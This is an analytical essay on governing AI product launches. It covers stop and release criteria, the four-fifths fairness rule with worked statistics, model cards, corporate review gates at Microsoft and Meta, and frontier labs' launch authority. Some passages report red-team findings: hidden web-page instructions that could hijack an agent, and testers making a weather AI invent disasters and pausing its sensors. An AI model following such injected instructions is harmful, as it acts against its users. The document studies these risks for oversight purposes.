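Some harms are impossible to list in advance, and a company could have a weaker rule for those. Anyone could pause a project for two weeks over an unlisted harm, but only a listed condition could end it without a fresh decision. The pause would give the team time to investigate without letting one person's hunch end the project. However, managers would again be deciding what to do after they had spent the money, which is the problem the original rule was meant to solve.

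### Good projects that a rule would stop

The easier it is to stop a project, the more good ones a company will stop by mistake. Suppose staff make 100 proposals and 5 of them are seriously harmful. A rule catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 10% of the rest. On average, it stops 4 harmful projects and 9.5 acceptable ones, or 13.5 in total. The share of stopped projects that are harmful is

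$$\frac{0.8 \times 5}{0.8 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 95} = \frac{4}{13.5} \approx 30\%.$$

About 70% of the stopped projects would be acceptable, and their sponsors would be right to complain. This happens even though the rule catches most of the harmful projects, because acceptable proposals outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1. If only one proposal in 100 were harmful, about 7% of the stopped projects would be harmful, and managers would soon come to see the rule as a nuisance.

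If we add an appeal and every sponsor uses it, a careful panel might clear 80% of the acceptable projects and 10% of the harmful ones. A panel that can't tell the difference might clear 80% of everything, perhaps because it gives way to any sponsor who is senior enough.

| | Harmful projects stopped | Acceptable projects stopped | Share of stopped projects that are harmful | Harmful projects that go ahead |
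|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | – | 5 |
| Rule without appeal | 4 | 9.5 | 30% | 1 |
| Rule with a careful panel | 3.6 | 1.9 | 65% | 1.4 |
| Rule with a panel that can't tell the difference | 0.8 | 1.9 | 30% | 4.2 |

The careful panel rescues 7.6 acceptable projects and lets through 0.4 harmful ones, a ratio of 19 to 1. The appeal is therefore worth having unless releasing a harmful project is more than 19 times as bad as losing an acceptable one. The company should clearly allow an appeal for a tool that might waste an afternoon for a few people, but it might want a panel that is much harder to persuade when a tool might wrongly cut thousands of people off from benefits.

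With the other panel, 4.2 of the 5 harmful projects go ahead, so the company has almost undone its rule. But the number of acceptable projects stopped is 1.9 in both cases, so someone who looked only at that figure might conclude that the appeals were working equally well.

Appeals are also lopsided, because a sponsor has a strong reason to challenge a stop, while the people a wrongly approved project would hurt probably haven't heard of it. A company could let staff appeal against approvals too, but in this example they would be looking for one harmful project among the 86.5 that the rule let through.

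Real companies don't know these percentages, because nobody finds out whether a project that never launched would have hurt anyone. They can still track how often appeals succeed, whose succeed, and which approved projects later cause trouble. If senior sponsors nearly always win their appeals and junior ones don't, the panel is probably giving more weight to who the sponsor is than to the project itself.

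### The case for not building at all

A stop criterion assumes that a project should go ahead unless something is wrong with it. *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (Baumer and Silberman, 2011) argues that designers should also ask whether a situation calls for technology at all, and proposes three questions.

One reason to end a project at the scoping stage is that a low-tech or no-tech approach would work just as well. For example, someone suggested putting temperature sensors in a garden to work out where to plant tomatoes. Gardeners have managed without sensors for hundreds of years, and a beginner could ask a neighbour, who might also know about the soil and the rain. Another reason is that the technology would do more harm than the situation it addresses. Churchgoers in one study hesitated over a handheld device for taking notes during services because it might disturb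 their "inner stillness".

The remaining question is whether the technology solves the real problem or only a version of it that a computer can handle. A carbon calculator can show that a hybrid car emits less than an ordinary one, but it can't weigh the lower emissions against the pollution from the hybrid's battery, and it does little to encourage people to consider cycling instead.

Employee monitoring does badly on all three questions. A manager who wants to know why a team is behind could ask the team. Being watched may make people anxious and resentful, which could be worse than a missed deadline. And software that counts keystrokes measures only typing, so someone who spends the morning thinking through a difficult problem looks idle. A sponsor would reply that people don't always tell their manager the truth, and that nobody can talk to 5,000 employees every week. Asking the questions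 doesn't settle that dispute, but to answer them the sponsor has to explain why the company needs software.

Sometimes a project's aim is objectionable, and better software makes things worse. Passi and Barocas describe how universities use predictions to decide whom to offer financial aid. A university can give one poor student a $20,000 scholarship, or split the money into four discounts for richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. The four pay the rest of their fees, bringing in an extra $240,000 over four years. The more accurately the university predicts who will respond to a discount, the more it gains by passing over the poor student. Testing the model for errors wouldn't reveal this problem, because the model would be doing what the university wanted.

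Baumer and Silberman, who had built computer systems themselves, told researchers to keep building. They support their questions with examples, mostly about environmental sustainability, but give no evidence that teams that ask them make better decisions. Not building also has drawbacks. Chappidi and Singh cite a study in which members of the public disliked using technology for its own sake but also worried about the benefits they would lose if nobody developed certain AI tools.

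Barocas and colleagues ask a more practical question: how can someone who thinks a project is unacceptable defend that view to their superiors? They also ask whether people who call for a halt want to reject a technology for good or only until there are rules for it. A Reformer would benefit from having an answer, since a manager may agree to wait for rules but refuse to give up the technology permanently.

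### Projects that organisations have stopped

In practice, organisations seldom seem to use anything like Praveen's criterion. Chappidi and Singh searched for abandoned systems in a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies, as it stood in October 2025. They found 91, dating from 2016 to 2025, and ethical concerns had contributed to the abandonment of 81. But 77 had already launched, and only about 5% were abandoned as proposals. Many of the organisations were responding to public outcry, journalists or campaigners.

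A database of controversies is bound to contain mostly launched products and ethical complaints, because outsiders rarely hear about projects that are cancelled internally. So Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects and five more that they thought their organisation should have abandoned. Ethical concerns played a part in only three of these 17. Development problems, such as poor data or a model that didn't work well enough, played a part in 14, and a lack of money, time or expertise in nine.

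Chappidi and Singh surveyed a small sample recruited through professional networks, so the exact numbers don't mean much. Still, the contrast with the database is large, and it fits what happened at CarCorp. Most respondents reported no particular process for deciding whether to abandon a project. Chappidi and Singh also found that very few responsible AI tools present abandonment as acceptable.

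One project that continued was software for extracting details from leases. The practitioner had warned that it might produce made-up information, but the client wanted an AI solution. A stop criterion that binds only the company's staff wouldn't help much in that case. The company would have to put the criterion in the contract, or at least get the client to agree to it before work began, as Praveen had hoped to do.

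Chappidi and Singh suggest discouraging ethically risky projects by drawing attention to their costs and practical obstacles. Measurement problems may be the most promising obstacle to raise. One practitioner's team wanted to identify fishing vessels with a high risk of labour abuses, but found that it couldn't properly measure what it wanted to predict and stopped while still defining the problem. The developers of an algorithm meant to predict criminality had the same trouble but abandoned the algorithm only after building it.

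A Reformer could therefore propose that a project stops unless the team can show, during scoping, that the data measure what the team claims to predict. Managers who don't care about employees' privacy may still not want to pay for software that counts typing as productivity. But this condition only stops tools that don't work. Software that measured productivity accurately would pass, even though managers would rely on it more and employees might have even more reason to object.

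## Release criteria: conditions a product must meet before launch

A release criterion is a condition a product must meet before launch, such as the fairness and privacy conditions Praveen wanted. The review by Deng and colleagues includes several studies from 2024 and 2025 that describe leading firms requiring AI tools to meet specific risk thresholds before deployment. The effectiveness of such a requirement depends heavily on its wording.

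### One product, two tests

Suppose a company is building software that reads job applications and picks who gets an interview. During scoping, the team agreed to stop if the software would analyse applicants' faces or use information they hadn't supplied. It would do neither, so the project went ahead. A year later, the team tests the finished software on past applications, and it picks 60% of the men and 45% of the women. The company's release criterion is that each sex's selection rate must be at least 80% of the other's. The product fails because the women's rate is only 75% of the men's.

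Nobody could have measured that gap during scoping, when there was no software to test. The release criterion also moves the burden of proof from critics to the team. Under the stop criterion, the project continued unless a critic pointed to a feature that the team had ruled out, whereas now the product cannot launch until the team shows that it is good enough.

It is easy to write a release criterion that accidentally lets a team skip testing. Under the rule "The product may launch unless testing finds a serious gap", a team that never tests for a gap can launch. US regulators anticipated a similar problem in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), in the Code of Federal Regulations. If an employer hasn't kept the required data on whom it selects, and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer that the selection process disadvantages that group.

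A release criterion also restricts a launch more than a principle or a duty to document does. A team whose software scores 0.75 could sincerely claim to follow the principle "we treat applicants fairly". It could also satisfy a duty to report selection rates by reporting that score, and still launch the product.

### What a criterion has to specify

The 80% figure comes from the four-fifths rule in those guidelines. US agencies have used the rule for decades to spot possible discrimination in hiring, so they have had to work out many of the details a release criterion needs.

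The result of a ratio test can depend on whether it compares selection rates or rejection rates. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other agencies officially explain the guidelines, gives the example of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record. This disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The shares who remain eligible are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, which is well above 0.8. But Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified, so the agencies would count this as adverse impact (a substantial difference in selection rates that disadvantages a group).

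The criterion must also name the groups to compare. The agencies compare men with women, and each racial or ethnic group with the one that has the highest selection rate. They don't require comparisons between combinations such as Black women and white men, because they think a process that is fair to each sex and each race is unlikely to disadvantage a combination. But it can if, for example, equal numbers of four groups apply and the software picks 50% of white men, 60% of white women, 60% of Black men and 40% of Black women. The rates are then 55% for men and 50% for women, and 55% for white applicants and 50% for Black applicants. Both ratios are 0.91, but the rate for Black women is two-thirds of the rate for white women and Black men.

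A company testing hiring software also has to decide which people to count. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, give the example of women applying to be firefighters in Brooklyn. An analyst could compare the women hired with the population of Brooklyn or with that of New York City, and the choice can decide a legal case. Similarly, the company could count applicants for one kind of job or applicants for all of them.

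Besides a threshold and a sample size, the criterion needs a named person to sign off the result, preferably someone who loses nothing if the launch slips. It also needs a consequence for failure. Under the guidelines, an employer whose hiring test fails the four-fifths rule may keep using it if the employer can show it is a valid measure for the job. A company could instead require a fix and a retest, or allow a launch only for the jobs where the software passed. If the criterion doesn't specify a consequence, people will choose one at the launch meeting, when the product is finished and customers are waiting.

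### The same result with 100 people and with 1,000

Software that picks 60% of men and 45% of women in the long run won't produce exactly those rates in every test. If a test with *n* men and *n* women does produce them, the 95% interval for the gap is

$$(0.60 - 0.45) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{n} + \frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{n}}.$$

A 95% confidence interval contains the true gap in about 95% of repeated tests. With 100 people per group, the interval here runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points, so the true gap could be trivial or large. With 1,000 per group, it runs from about 11 to 19 points.

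The table also shows the interval for the ratio and two kinds of mistake. In both cases, the company passes any software with a measured ratio of at least 0.8.

| People per group | Interval for the gap (points) | Interval for the ratio | Chance of passing software with a true ratio of 0.75 | Chance of failing software that picks 60% of both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 to 29 | 0.57 to 0.98 | 32% | 5% |
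| 400 | 8 to 22 | 0.66 to 0.86 | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 11 to 19 | 0.69 to 0.82 | 7% | under 0.1% |

With 100 people per group, the faulty software passes about a third of the time. If the team can test three times, with new applicants each time, the chance of at least one pass is about 69%. The criterion therefore has to set the number of attempts as well as the sample size. Even with 1,000 people per group, the ratio's interval includes 0.8, so the team can be confident that there is a gap but not quite confident that the software breaks the rule.

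Someone has to decide whether that doubt counts for or against release. A sponsor might suggest failing the software only if the gap is statistically significant, meaning that the interval excludes zero, but this rule makes it easier to pass with a small test. With 40 people per group and the same selection rates as before, the interval runs from about −7 to 37 points, so the software passes.

The company could instead require the whole interval for the ratio to be above 0.8. If the software picks 60% of both men and women in the test, just over 100 people per group is enough. If it picks 60% of men and 54% of women, the team needs about 420 per group. This rule is the better release criterion because testing too few people makes the product more likely to fail, which gives the team a reason to test more.

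The agencies are more lenient about small samples. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white one is 0.75. The agencies wouldn't assume adverse impact here, because hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would have made the Black selection rate the higher of the two. That is reasonable for a regulator deciding whether to act against an employer, but a company that hasn't launched yet can usually collect more data before anyone gets hurt.

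Sometimes it can't, because a group makes up very few of the applicants. The guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere, and a release criterion could do the same. With these choices made, the company's criterion might read:

> The software must pass one test before it launches for a type of job. The test uses applications for that type of job from at least 1,000 men and 1,000 women, none of which the team used to build the software. The software passes if the 95% interval for the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is entirely above 0.8. The head of testing signs the result. If the software fails, the team must change it and test it on new applications.

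This covers only sex, so the company would need similar wording for other groups.

### Where the number comes from

Engineers often want a threshold, which is reasonable because they can't build to a standard that nobody states. The 0.8 threshold is what the EEOC calls a "rule of thumb" for directing the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies, and it was never a legal definition of fairness.

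Courts ask a longer series of questions when they decide whether a neutral-looking practice has an unlawful disparate impact on a protected group. Watkins and colleagues explain that courts look for a suitable comparison population and an appropriate statistical test, and give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule. An employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the business. In lending, a bank must use a less discriminatory model if it finds one that works for its purposes. Engineers cannot look up a number beforehand that settles these questions.

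Software has nonetheless turned the rule of thumb into a pass mark. Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness tools in 2022, and six suggested the 80% threshold. One of them, Aequitas, also applied it to other measures, such as how often a model wrongly flags people from each group. Only Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but they found that this didn't make one data scientist think harder about what the number should be. After failing to find a threshold in Fairlearn, this person used the 80% figure from IBM's rival toolkit.

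Ethical principles don't determine the threshold either. A ratio of 0.8 means that an employer interviews 12 fewer women than men per 100 applicants of each sex if it interviews 60% of men, but one fewer if it interviews 5%. Which gap is worse depends on what the applicants lose and whether the employer has a good reason for the gap.

Borrowing a threshold from the government is also risky because the government can withdraw it. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives the US government legal advice, concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. OPM, the federal personnel agency, responded by removing the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind its own version, and National Law Review reported that final action was scheduled for November 2026 and would take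 effect from January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers can still be liable for disparate impact without the guidelines. But a company that chose 0.8 only because regulators used it would now need another reason for that threshold.

### Numbers, judgement and safety cases

The main argument for a numerical threshold is that, near a deadline, a junior tester can report a result of 0.75 instead of arguing with the head of sales. A threshold also lets the company compare products and lets a team know early what it has to achieve.

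But people will aim for the number rather than for what it represents. The hiring software could reach 0.8 by raising the share of women it picks from 45% to 48%, or by cutting the share of men from 60% to 56.25%. In the second case, the company passes without interviewing any more women. The Justice Department made a related complaint that the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination by exposing them to liability for unequal outcomes. Former agency leaders dispute the legal argument. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they cite years of Supreme Court decisions that treat the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. Whoever is right about the law, a threshold gives people a reason to adjust results group by group.

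Reasoned judgement handles such cases better. A reviewer can ask why the software favours men, whether that difference predicts anything about the job, and whether another version would work as well with a smaller gap. The reviewer could then have good reasons to reach different decisions on two products with the same ratio. But a reviewer who wants to launch can nearly always find a reason to, and without a fixed standard, others would find it hard to prove the reviewer wrong.

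A safety case combines the two. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Safety cases are common in industries like aviation and nuclear power. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) propose extending the method to goals such as fairness. Developers first state a claim and define its terms. They then choose how to argue for it, explain that choice, fill in the argument and attach the evidence.

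For the hiring software, the team might claim that it is fair enough for shortlisting warehouse workers at one employer. They could argue that the ratio is above 0.8, that the remaining gap reflects skills the job requires, and that no equally accurate version has a smaller gap. The evidence would be the test results, a study comparing the software's choices with later job performance, and a record of the alternatives the team tried. A critic can then challenge a specific part of the argument. For instance, if the performance ratings came from managers who favoured men, the argument about skills fails even if the ratio is above 0.8.

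The team writing an assurance case usually wants to launch, and may select evidence that supports its claim. A long, well-organised argument can make a weak product look thoroughly examined. Burr and Leslie expect auditors and internal red teams (staff who look for faults) to scrutinise the case, but their scrutiny helps only if someone has the authority to reject it. In a heavily regulated industry that may be a regulator, but a company writing a case for its own use has to give one of its own staff that authority.

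The best design for the hiring software is probably a threshold that blocks launch by default, with a written case required for any exception. The four-fifths rule works similarly: an employer with a low ratio must justify its hiring test. The company should count the exceptions, because the threshold has no effect if every product gets one.

### Model cards and the launch decision

A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended use, how its developers tested it and how well it performs for different groups. Datasheets describe datasets in a similar way, and system cards describe whole systems. Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly use all three.

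These documents provide evidence for a release decision. If the card shows that the team tested the hiring software only on applications for office jobs, the person signing can refuse to approve it for warehouse jobs. A card can also reveal that a team chose a fairness measure to suit its results. In a 2023 study that Deng and colleagues review, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model with the ones they picked. If they had recorded their chosen measure on the card before testing, a reader could have noticed that they later relied on a different one.

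Burr and Leslie think such documents are useful but "nowhere near enough", because they don't change how people design and build systems. A card can also replace the decision it was meant to inform. This happens when nothing written on the card could delay the launch and the approver checks only that the team has filled in every box. A card that accurately reports a ratio of 0.75 would pass that check.

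Practitioners in several of the reviewed studies described documentation becoming a mere compliance task in this way. This can do harm as well as waste effort. Deng and colleagues cite legal research in which courts accepted companies' formal procedures as evidence of diligence even though their practices hadn't changed. A company might therefore be safer in court with a card that everyone ignored than with no card. A simple precaution is to put the release criterion, the test result, the decision and the decision-maker's name on the card's first page, so that anyone can check whether the decision matches the criterion and the result.

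### Open-ended outputs

If a company adds a language model that summarises each job application for recruiters, there is no selection rate to calculate, because the model doesn't select anyone. It might describe a man's year out of work as "independent consulting" and a woman's as "a career gap", and somebody has to judge whether that is bias. Deng and colleagues report from recent studies that practitioners struggle to define a "fair output" for generative AI, because the possible outputs are so varied and it is often unclear which groups they affect.

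A single pass mark would also count minor and serious failures equally. If 99% of summaries must be acceptable, the other 1% could contain clumsy sentences or invented criminal convictions. Chatbots are even harder to assess. A chatbot could manipulate someone over an hour without giving any single reply that a tester would reject. The reviewed studies describe difficulty using existing tools to assess made-up answers, inappropriate tone and emotional manipulation, and practitioners want tools that evaluate whole conversations.

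Detecting rare failures reliably requires very large tests. If testers find no invented convictions in *n* summaries, the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean summaries, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 300 invented convictions in every 100,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 clean summaries. These figures assume that the test applications resemble the real ones and that the checkers notice every invention.

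The company also may not control everything it needs to test. It probably gets the language model from a supplier that hasn't seen the job applications, and it knows little about how the supplier built the model. The employers using the software may be the only ones with data on applicants' race or sex. If the supplier updates the model, the company's test results may no longer apply, so the criterion should require a new test after each update.

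The company can still set useful standards by treating each problem separately. It could give recruiters the same applications with and without summaries and compare whom they invite to interview, so that it can use selection rates and the four-fifths ratio again. Invented convictions would need a separate, much stricter limit. These standards are possible because the summaries feed into one decision that the company can observe. A general-purpose chatbot has no such single decision. The same model may help one person write a poem and another decide whether to stop taking a medicine, and a failure rate that is acceptable for poems could be disastrous for medical decisions.

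## Review gates in practice: what companies' approval processes change

Large technology companies often apply release criteria at a review, where people outside the product team look at the evidence and decide what has to change before launch. Reviewers of the hiring software with the ratio of 0.75 would see that test result. Whether anyone then fixes the software depends on who reads the result, how much time is left and whether the reader has the authority to refuse approval.

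### What reviewers could get fixed

*Minimum Viable Ethics* covers this stage in unusual detail. Between February and July 2023, its researchers interviewed 26 people in the US who worked on AI ethics at eight companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Half were at social media companies and half at companies that sell to other businesses. Most were engineers or product managers, and five were contractors or volunteers. The researchers didn't recruit legal or policy staff, or the product teams the participants dealt with.

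The companies with the most developed processes had added a responsible AI review to the privacy, security and accessibility reviews that every release already had to pass. One participant called it "just another thing that teams have to go through". The review was optional at first, and ethics staff had to chase product teams to take part. It became compulsory once senior leaders supported it. By then, product teams were used to requests from the ethics staff, who knew what to ask for.

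In a typical review, legal and policy staff flagged the riskier products. The product team then wrote an assessment of the possible harms and supplied its performance and fairness results, often again each time the product went to a wider audience. Ethics staff and senior leaders read these documents and formed their own view, and some leaders asked whether the team had picked its most flattering data. Particular people had to approve each stage.

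The reviewers then divided the problems by urgency. The product team had to make essential changes before release, while slower fixes got lower priority and were scheduled for a later version. That can be sensible if the first version goes to a small group, but postponed fixes compete with everything else the product team wants to build. Product teams planned in periods of two weeks to three months, so they tended to put off longer work repeatedly unless it was one of their official goals.

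Quick fixes were therefore popular. Before some public demonstrations, one company added a list of blocked words across all its products, which broke other systems. Participants at different companies also said that staff had already known about some of the faults that made the news after generative AI products launched.

Product teams could block a change in several ways. When ethics staff wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product, the product team kept the feature, which it considered a selling point, and accepted more cautious recommendations elsewhere. Another team didn't give reviewers access to a version that matched what customers would use, so the reviewers had to write their own scripts to collect the product's outputs. Some teams kept their release dates secret. Even at a company with well-defined release procedures, an applied scientist brought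 in three months before a major launch was told that it didn't matter what they found.

Other product teams helped, usually because someone on them cared about the subject or because the two teams shared a performance target. Executive support also helped. Legal backing was the most dependable, since a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could overrule any number of executives who objected. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if leaving a problem unfixed posed no legal risk and fixing it would clearly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road".

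The title refers to this pattern by analogy with a "minimum viable product", the simplest version a company can release. The ethics work that survived was mostly work that also reduced legal risk, improved the product or ended a scandal. It still has some value for the people it protects, but a reviewer who cares about a small group of users and has no law to cite is in a much weaker position, even where the review is compulsory.

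The interviews are better evidence of what reviewers asked for than of why their requests were turned down. Many participants could explain their measurements at length but knew little about how product teams made the final decision. Several thought this was appropriate, because their job was to supply information for the product manager to weigh against everything else.

### Microsoft's sensitive-use review

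Microsoft describes its process step by step in its own documents, chiefly the *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). An employee with a new generative AI product first answers a few factual questions. Software uses the answers to assign a risk level and send the team the requirements that apply. Over the past year, Microsoft revised the rules behind this step so that non-experts could use them, and added quality checks to catch products given the wrong requirements.

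The team also considers what people might do with the product. In its filing for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a scheme in which companies describe how they manage AI risks, Microsoft distinguishes restricted, sensitive and unsupported uses. Its Office of Responsible AI sets specific limits on restricted uses, and the team must notify that office of any sensitive use and take extra steps. Unsupported uses are those that people could foreseeably try but that the team didn't design or test for, or that Microsoft advises customers to avoid. The team identifies these during its impact assessment. If Microsoft made the hiring software, choosing whom to interview would be a sensitive use, and applying a version built for warehouse jobs to nurses would be an unsupported one.

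A use counts as sensitive if it could do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict someone's human rights

The test covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a team can't avoid review by describing an innocent purpose. Once a case qualifies, the office advises the team on risks and safeguards, the team tests the product, and reviewers check the results before release.

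Copilot Cowork qualified because it is an agent that can act for its user, sending emails and managing calendars in their work account. Microsoft's reviewers and red team identified the main risks, including that a web page or document could contain hidden instructions that hijack the agent. The product team made Cowork ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. It also made Cowork refuse to evaluate an individual employee's performance, a use close to the monitoring that troubled Praveen. Microsoft released the agent to a limited group in March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

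One worry about Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, was that people leave out important details. Someone who asks about calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. The product team made the software ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. Copilot Health first launched only to selected US adults, because the team had studied that group.

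These are real safeguards, but it is hard to know how many resulted from the review. Having an agent ask before sending an email is a fairly obvious safeguard, and the product team may have planned it from the start. Microsoft also chose which cases to publish.

The company's totals are similarly limited because they don't include how many cases ended in approval, changes or refusal. Between July 2025 and June 2026, it handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases and more than 450 sensitive-use cases. It has received over 1,900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019, almost a quarter of them in that one year. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom products for particular customers. These figures show that the review team is busy and sees new kinds of product.

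The word "review" can mean different things. Microsoft describes the 2,500 cases in one place as releases it assessed and in another as submissions for expert guidance. A team can get guidance without anyone deciding whether the team may launch. The previous year's summary, Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), states that oversight covered every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, but this does not show what effect the oversight had.

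In 2023, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported Microsoft's claim that it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications. Refusals are about the clearest sign that a review gate works, so a yearly count of them, with a short description of each case, would be more informative than the total number of submissions.

### Meta's automated risk review

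Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents and interviews that Meta's human risk assessors used to have to approve new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before they reached billions of users. The assessors asked, for example, whether a feature might violate privacy, harm children or spread false information. A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made privacy reviews compulsory.

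The documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, get an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. Human review would no longer be the default, and the product team would decide which projects needed it, such as those with new kinds of risk.

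Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that human experts still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But Allyn and Bond saw documents in which the company considered automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, said that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and aren't judged primarily on privacy.

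In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. The company said technology could now handle routine work (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*). Radical Compliance reported more than 100 job losses in privacy and risk management (*Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*).

By March 2026, Meta was presenting the new system as a success. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes that AI now fills in documents, finds the applicable legal requirements and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still working. In most cases AI does a "first pass", and experts check for accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year and wants manual processes to be the fallback.

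Finding risks earlier would be an improvement, because an engineer who learns about a privacy problem while writing the code can fix it in an afternoon, whereas a reviewer who finds it a week before launch has to argue for a delay. Protti says the system finds risks earlier and that the results are clear, but gives no figures for errors, changed products or incidents. It is also unclear whether "double checking" means a person reviews every decision or only a sample.

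Suppose AI decides 18,000 cases a year and wrongly clears a serious problem in 1% of them, or 180 cases. If experts check 900 cases at random, they will find about nine of the 180. That is enough to estimate the error rate at roughly 0.5% to 2%, so Meta could use the audit to see whether the system is getting worse. But the other 171 products would launch with their problems. To catch more of them, the experts would have to work out which cases are most likely to be wrong, and the questionnaire may not contain enough information for that.

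*Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, from the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), goes further, arguing that AI can't accurately assess risks that depend on who will use a product and in what setting. That claim is too sweeping, given how quickly the models are improving, and tired human reviewers miss things too. The more durable objection is about incentives, because even a perfect AI reviewer would depend on what the product team told it, and in the 2025 plan the same team confirmed its own compliance.

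There are reasons not to rely on Meta's description alone. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion over false public statements about its data privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The ruling concerns the company's honesty on a subject closely related to risk review, though not risk review itself. Outside supervision is also in dispute. In November, Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported that Meta was arguing that a federal court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over its $5 billion privacy settlement from 2020.

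### Who decides at the AI laboratories

Companies that build the most capable models also have written frameworks for severe risks, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. These frameworks are unusually explicit about who decides whether to launch a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise theirs often, so the roles described below, which come from the 2025 versions, may have changed.

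Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they choose, decides whether to launch and can accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. The advisers therefore can't stop a launch unless the chief executive or the board agrees with them.

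Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to go ahead with a model. If they went ahead with one that needed stronger safeguards, they had to share the decision and the feedback on it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Staff could report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, but this reporting channel did not let them block a launch that complied with it.

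Under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability could go on general release only after a corporate governance body had judged its safety case adequate. A committee may be harder to pressure than one executive. But the framework listed several councils that might decide and did not specify which would do so in a given case, so an employee with an objection would first have to find out which council was responsible.

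OpenAI and Anthropic also included an exception under which each might relax its requirements if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. One defence of this is that holding back achieves little once the danger already exists. But management then decides whether the condition has been met, just when a rival's launch gives it the strongest commercial reason not to delay.

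### When testers find something

All of these decision-makers depend on what testers tell them. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with those who did. The interviewees worked for technology companies, outside testing firms, universities and government projects, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

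Red teaming often came late. Eleven participants described testing that began after the software had been built, and in four cases it came just before public release. A serious finding at that point means expensive repairs and a missed deadline, so managers had a reason to hope for minor findings. On the fifth day, one tester's boss hinted that they should let the colleagues defending the system (the "blue team") win to avoid trouble later.

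Another tester worked on weather prediction software. The testers first got it to produce reports of invented disasters, which the company's leaders thought might make good social media promotion. Then the testers found a way into the underlying system and paused the weather sensors connected to the AI. The defending team had no way to fix this, and the leaders were furious and ordered the testers to stop.

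In that case, the finding reached people with authority, who responded by ending the search. A launch committee that sees a short list of faults can't tell whether the product is good or the testers had to stop early. One simple remedy is to require the test report to list every planned test that wasn't run, who cancelled it and why.

A test can also be too narrow to find problems. One expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot repeat them. This is a good way to check for those terms, but it won't reveal whether the chatbot gives a frightened teenager dangerous advice. An engineer at an online retailer said the company didn't want to be the least compliant in its industry but was happy to be the second least.

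The app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually is a more encouraging case. Its early test results didn't meet Apple's App Store standard, which put the company under a lot of pressure. The tester joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. But the director couldn't overrule Apple, which probably helped the testers more than any internal procedure would have.

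Ren and colleagues heard only from people on or near the testing side, and a manager might say the weather team had gone beyond its assignment. The sample is also too small, and too concentrated in one country, to show how common such cases are. But the study fits the account of the applied scientist, a different kind of reviewer in a different country, who was told their findings wouldn't matter.

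### What would show that a gate works

The number of reviews is the easiest measure to publish but one of the least informative. Refusals, alterations, when reviewers get involved, and incidents after approval are all more informative, although each can mislead.

| Measure | How it can mislead | Companies' own evidence | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
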